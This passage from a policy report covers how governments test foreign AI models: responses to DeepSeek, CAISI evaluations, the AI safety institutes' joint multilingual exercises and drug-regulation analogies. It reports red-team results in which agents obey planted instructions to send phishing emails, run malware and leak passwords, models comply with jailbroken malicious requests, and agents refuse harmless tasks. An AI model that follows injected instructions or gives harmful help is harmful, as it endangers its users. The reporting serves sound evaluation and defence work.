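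carvao sees a similar motive in China and the United States, since both governments want to see powerful models early in case enforcement after release comes too late. The essay also warns that a safety review without clear limits can drift into a licensing regime. China is a fair example of the danger, because a regulator that can block a launch over pathogens can block it over politics too.

### DeepSeek and the laws that governments already had

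DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its app was among the most downloaded in many countries. No foreign government had tested it beforehand. Four of the responses show how differently governments can act after the event:

| Country | Legal ground | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | EU data protection law | DeepSeek's reply that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it | On 30 January 2025 the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already left Italian app stores |
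| Australia | Security rules for government bodies | A threat assessment by the Home Affairs department | On 4 February the department banned DeepSeek from government devices. The public could keep using it |
| South Korea | Personal information law | An inspection of the service, which found that it sent users' prompts to a company in China without consent | New downloads stopped on 15 February and resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek made changes |
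| Germany | EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act | DeepSeek's failure to show that Germans' data was protected in China | In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, and left the removal decision to them |

The regulators asked where the data went or who might be able to demand it. They did not base any of these measures on a test of what the model could do. Their questions were proper ones to ask about an app, and existing laws let governments ask them quickly. Italy went from its first inquiry to an order in two days. South Korea probably achieved the most, because it looked at actual data flows and got the company to change them.

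But these orders could not restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so a hospital in Seoul or Milan could download them and run the model on its own computers without sending any data to China. Doing so would have dealt with most of the privacy complaint, but it would not have shown whether the model was easy to misuse.

### What CAISI found in the Chinese models

CAISI looked at that question in September 2025. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built privately with universities and other agencies.

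In one security experiment, testers planted malicious instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on frontier American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.

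For a hospital that wants an agent to read its email, the hijacking result is more useful than all four regulators' measures together, because it applies wherever the model runs. However, the evaluation came from the US government, which has an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", an argument that would also apply to American AI in other countries. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but its published findings include no equivalent test for American narratives.

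Bias of that kind affects a tester's choice of questions more than the accuracy of the answers. The DeepSeek weights are also public, so a government that doubts the jailbreaking result can repeat the test itself. It can't do that with CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July.

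The V4 results show why a government might want private tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of advanced science questions, NIST gives V4 Pro 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, shows almost the same pattern as V4 Pro, with 87% on GPQA-Diamond and 41% on PortBench. PortBench may therefore be better at separating strong models, and the wider gap doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. Either way, a ministry that looked only at the science scores would think V4 Pro was closer to the frontier than it is.

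### Easy to test, impossible to withhold

Open weights remove most of the obstacles faced by AISI and the AI Office. Testers who download the model have white-box access without needing a treaty or statute, and can repeat tests as often as their computers allow. The developer doesn't set the deadline or see the questions. A small country can start testing on the day of release, though it still needs enough hardware to run a very large model.

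Testing can't start before the developer publishes the weights, though, because until then an open-weight model is as closed as any other. By the time a tester finds a problem, thousands of people may have copies. The Commission could ask DeepSeek to withdraw a model under Article 93, and DeepSeek could take down its own download page, but neither could delete those copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards, so a fix that DeepSeek made in response to a government's test would protect only people who chose to install it.

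A test of an open model is therefore mostly useful for deciding whether to use it and preparing for what others will do with it. If open models stay four to seven months behind in cyber ability, as AISI's tests suggested, an attack that only a closed frontier model can carry out in December may be possible with a free download between April and July. CAISI's estimate of eight months is a little longer, but it covers a single model and averages several fields. A country that has to wait for the open version finds out what it can do at the same time as attackers. If it learns in December what the closed models can do, it has at least a few months to patch its hospitals' networks.

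## Joint tests, local languages and relying on another country's results

Suppose a new American model has 100 serious faults and the American government's test finds 80. If a country deploying the model asks the same questions and scores the answers the same way, it pays for a test that finds the same 80 faults and none of the other 20. Now suppose the country's test is independent, meaning that it is just as likely to catch a fault the Americans missed as one they found. If it also catches 80% of all faults, it finds 16 of the 20 the Americans missed, leaving four undetected.

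The deploying country's testers don't have to be as good as the Americans, as long as they work differently. An independent test that catches only 40% of faults would still find eight of the 20 that the Americans missed, while an exact copy of the American test would find none of them. The real gain is probably smaller, because institutes use many of the same public benchmarks and a fault that one good team missed may be hard for anyone to find. The example also assumes that the Americans ran their own test correctly. If they didn't, an exact repeat could be very useful.

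### Singapore's case for testing locally

One way to test differently is to test in another language. Singapore's digital minister makes a broader comparison with aviation in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026). She points out that her country owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but couldn't run an air hub without caring how aircraft are built, repaired and guided.

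The comparison supports reliance at least as well as it supports testing. Countries that import airliners mostly rely on the safety certificate issued by the aviation authority in the maker's country, but keep the right to disagree with it. Singapore, for example, suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights in March 2019, a day before the American regulator did. Teo thinks full independence, with all of a country's AI kept within its own shores, is unachievable and gives "a false sense of security".

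In January 2026, Singapore held a contest in which people tried to break AI applications. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English than in Southeast Asian languages, even though their training had covered those languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* mentions an earlier contest in which over 350 people in nine countries probed four models for biased stereotypes. Because contestants look for failures, these contests are better at showing that a weakness exists than at showing how often it matters. Still, a hospital in Kuala Lumpur can't assume that a model that protects patient records in English will protect them in Malay.

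### Three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint tests. For the pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams then compared code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules for extracting its answers. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

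On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions and told the model to reason step by step. If three experienced institutes can differ this much on reading questions, they could easily differ more on whether a model helps someone plan a cyberattack.

The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, compared results across languages and had a separate cybersecurity part. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

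Human reviewers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, averaged across languages. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and none were more than about 15% worse. The gap was wider for jailbreaks, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, so testing in English doesn't always give the best results.

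Another language model also scored every answer. It disagreed with the human checkers most often in Japanese, at 18.9% of the time, compared with 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help anyway. A ministry that received only the automated scores would therefore tend to think the tested model was safer than it was.

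Some problems were visible only to people who knew the place as well as the language. When a user asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities, while the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour directly. The automated scorer did not detect the difference. Canada's annotator judged the Cantonese answers as a Hong Kong immigrant in Canada would, and found that a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked because the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. Most of these results come from a single run per language with few annotators, so the individual cases are probably more informative than small differences in the percentages.

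In July 2025 the Network reported on AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open one passed 23%. An agent could fail by acting unsafely, but also by refusing a harmless task or using its tools incorrectly, and some tools broke because of translation errors.

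Automated scoring was worse here than for conversations. The two scoring models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the scoring model and the language. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient than people. In the separate cybersecurity part of the testing, the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the testers changed. A foreign test result showing that a model completed half its hacking tasks therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks they were.

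### Taking part and having control

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced every member's part in all three exercises from the published reports:

| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 | Exercises in which it ran models, including the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language part and ran all its tests | Led the fraud and leakage part and ran its tests | 3 |
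| United Kingdom | Led and ran the cybersecurity part | Led and ran the cybersecurity part | 3 |
| Australia | Repeated tests in Mandarin | Proposed metrics and ran cybersecurity tests | 2 |
| Japan | Co-led the language part and repeated tests in Japanese | Translated and scored Japanese | 1 |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark and scored French | Added tasks and ran its own variations | 1 |
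| South Korea | Scored Korean and translated benchmarks | Ran variations in model size and settings | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Joined discussions and analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests | 1 |
| United States | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part | 1 |
| Canada | Translated and scored Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and scored Farsi | None recorded |
| Kenya | Scored Kiswahili | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and scored Kiswahili | None recorded |

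Adan and colleagues distinguish taking part in a test from controlling it. Control includes deciding what counts as harm, deciding how to score it, and having the computers and the models. Kenya gained some influence over the content in 2025, when it wrote tasks on phishing and impersonation, risks its officials had reason to care about. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide. Kenya's institute is the only one of the four that shaped the July exercise without leading it for which there is no record of running a model.

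Canada's position was close to Kenya's, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Canada may simply have preferred to do the language work. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from documents whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative, and that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work. The documents also sometimes conflict. The Australian government's page for *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists Japan among the leaders of the July exercise, but Adan and colleagues record it as a contributor.

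The lack of control also matters less when a country can repeat the exercise itself. Singapore published the prompts and metrics for the language exercise on an open testing platform, and both models were open-weight, so Kenya could repeat that exercise with enough computers and staff. Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one group of tasks, get direct access to the models and be free to publish separately. That would give Kenya useful experience, but the Network has no unreleased models of its own to provide.

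Kenya is the Network's only African member, and neither India nor any Latin American country belongs. Governments in these regions have said more about depending on foreign technology than about depending on foreign tests. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy calls for an African-owned approach to AI. Brazil's national plan, presented the same year, calls for Portuguese-language models trained on Brazilian data on grounds of sovereignty, and India's governance guidelines of November 2025 call for a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India. These aims are reasons to want local evidence, but none of the three documents explains how a government would get access to a foreign model before release.

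### What institutes can tell each other

A country that can't test a model might hope to see another country's results. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, sorts what the British and American institutes know by how much damage a leak could do. They can freely share testing software, standards, definitions of an AI incident and advice on running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and, once a model is released, its test results. By default, they should not share unreleased models, company secrets or pre-release test results with the whole Network, although they might share some of these with a trusted ally.

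Unfortunately, the last group includes what a health ministry needs if its hospitals are switching to a new model next month. Thurnherr has good reasons for caution, since a leak could help attackers and make companies less willing to cooperate.

But institutes can often share a finding without sharing the dangerous details behind it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's view that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous biological or cyber material and details of jailbreaks. An institute could tell a foreign ministry that a model's safeguards fail in Korean without passing on the prompts that defeated them. The ministry would have to trust the finding, but it could delay the rollout or limit what the model may do.

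### What drug regulators accept from each other

Medicines regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. Its annex on good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as cleanliness, record-keeping and quality control in drug factories, was rewritten in 2017. It lets each side use the other's factory inspections instead of sending its own inspectors. Neither side has to approve a drug because the other has, and both keep the right to inspect a factory themselves.

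Britain's medicines regulator relies on foreign decisions about the drugs themselves. Since January 2024, a company that already has approval from a trusted regulator, such as those of the United States, the EU, Japan or Singapore, can apply for a shorter British review under the International Recognition Procedure. The target is 60 days for simpler cases and 110 for others. The company submits the foreign regulator's assessment along with its own data, and the British regulator can still refuse approval.

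The British procedure looks like the better model for most deploying countries, because a country can rely on another's results without offering any of its own. Mutual recognition requires each side to have tests that the other wants to accept, which excludes countries without testers. The British procedure also suggests a way to get results that a foreign government doesn't share, because the company supplies the paperwork. A health ministry could require an American developer to show it CAISI's findings before it buys a model, though CAISI's agreements with developers might not allow them to share the findings.

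Trade law sets a similar standard for goods. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should accept each other's product tests whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. They may first check whether the testing body is competent. A model that hospitals use over the internet may count as a service and fall outside the agreement, but the same standard would be sensible for it.

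For AI, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, propose starting with joint evaluations and then "gradually" exploring mutual recognition of results. The Network has taken a step towards common methods with a guide for evaluators, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), named after the initials of its new title. The conditions that made the drug agreement work are mostly still missing, however:

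| Condition | Drug inspections | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Both sides enforce detailed and broadly equivalent manufacturing rules | The guide covers automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out safeguards, agents, human uplift studies and how to interpret results |
| Audits of each other's inspectors | American officials assessed each EU country's inspectorate, and the EU assessed the American one | Institutes have compared code and logs in joint exercises, but have no public scheme for certifying one another |
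| Secrecy agreements | A 2017 commitment lets the two sides exchange confidential inspection information, including trade secrets | Britain and the United States share some access and results. The Network has announced no general agreement |
| Legal duties | Manufacturers must admit inspectors, and a 2012 American law allows reliance on capable foreign inspectorates | The EU can demand access, perhaps only after release. British and American testing before release is voluntary |

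Common standards are the condition closest to being met. If every institute uses the same questions and scoring, their results become easier to accept, but a second test becomes more like the useless copy in the invented example. Thurnherr warns of a "monoculture" in which everyone shares the same blind spots. NAAIMES partly avoids this by seeking consistent scoring while letting evaluators vary how they prompt a model to bring out its full abilities. Institutes could also agree on how to document a test but each choose their own tasks.

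Audits would probably take longest. The Americans didn't finish recognising the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU until July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. AI institutes might move faster because there are only ten in the Network. But inspectors already knew fairly well what a safe factory looked like, and nobody can yet describe a safe frontier model with the same confidence.

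Models change faster than drugs, which is the usual objection to comparing the two. A manufacturer can't quietly alter the active ingredient of an approved pill, but a developer can update a model or its filters after the test, and a hospital may not notice. Testers should therefore record the exact version and safeguards they tested, and the result should lapse when either changes substantially. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly call for reviews after major updates and new tests after a developer fixes a problem. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and go deeper only if these reveal a possible problem, which would suit minor updates.

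The objection applies less to factory inspections than to drug approvals. A good inspection gives some confidence in later batches because it covers how the factory works, including how it handles changes and defects. Governments could inspect AI developers in the same way, by checking how a company tests each update, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. Other countries could rely on such an inspection for longer than on a test of one model. But it wouldn't show whether the version used this month by the hospital in Kuala Lumpur protects patient records in Malay.
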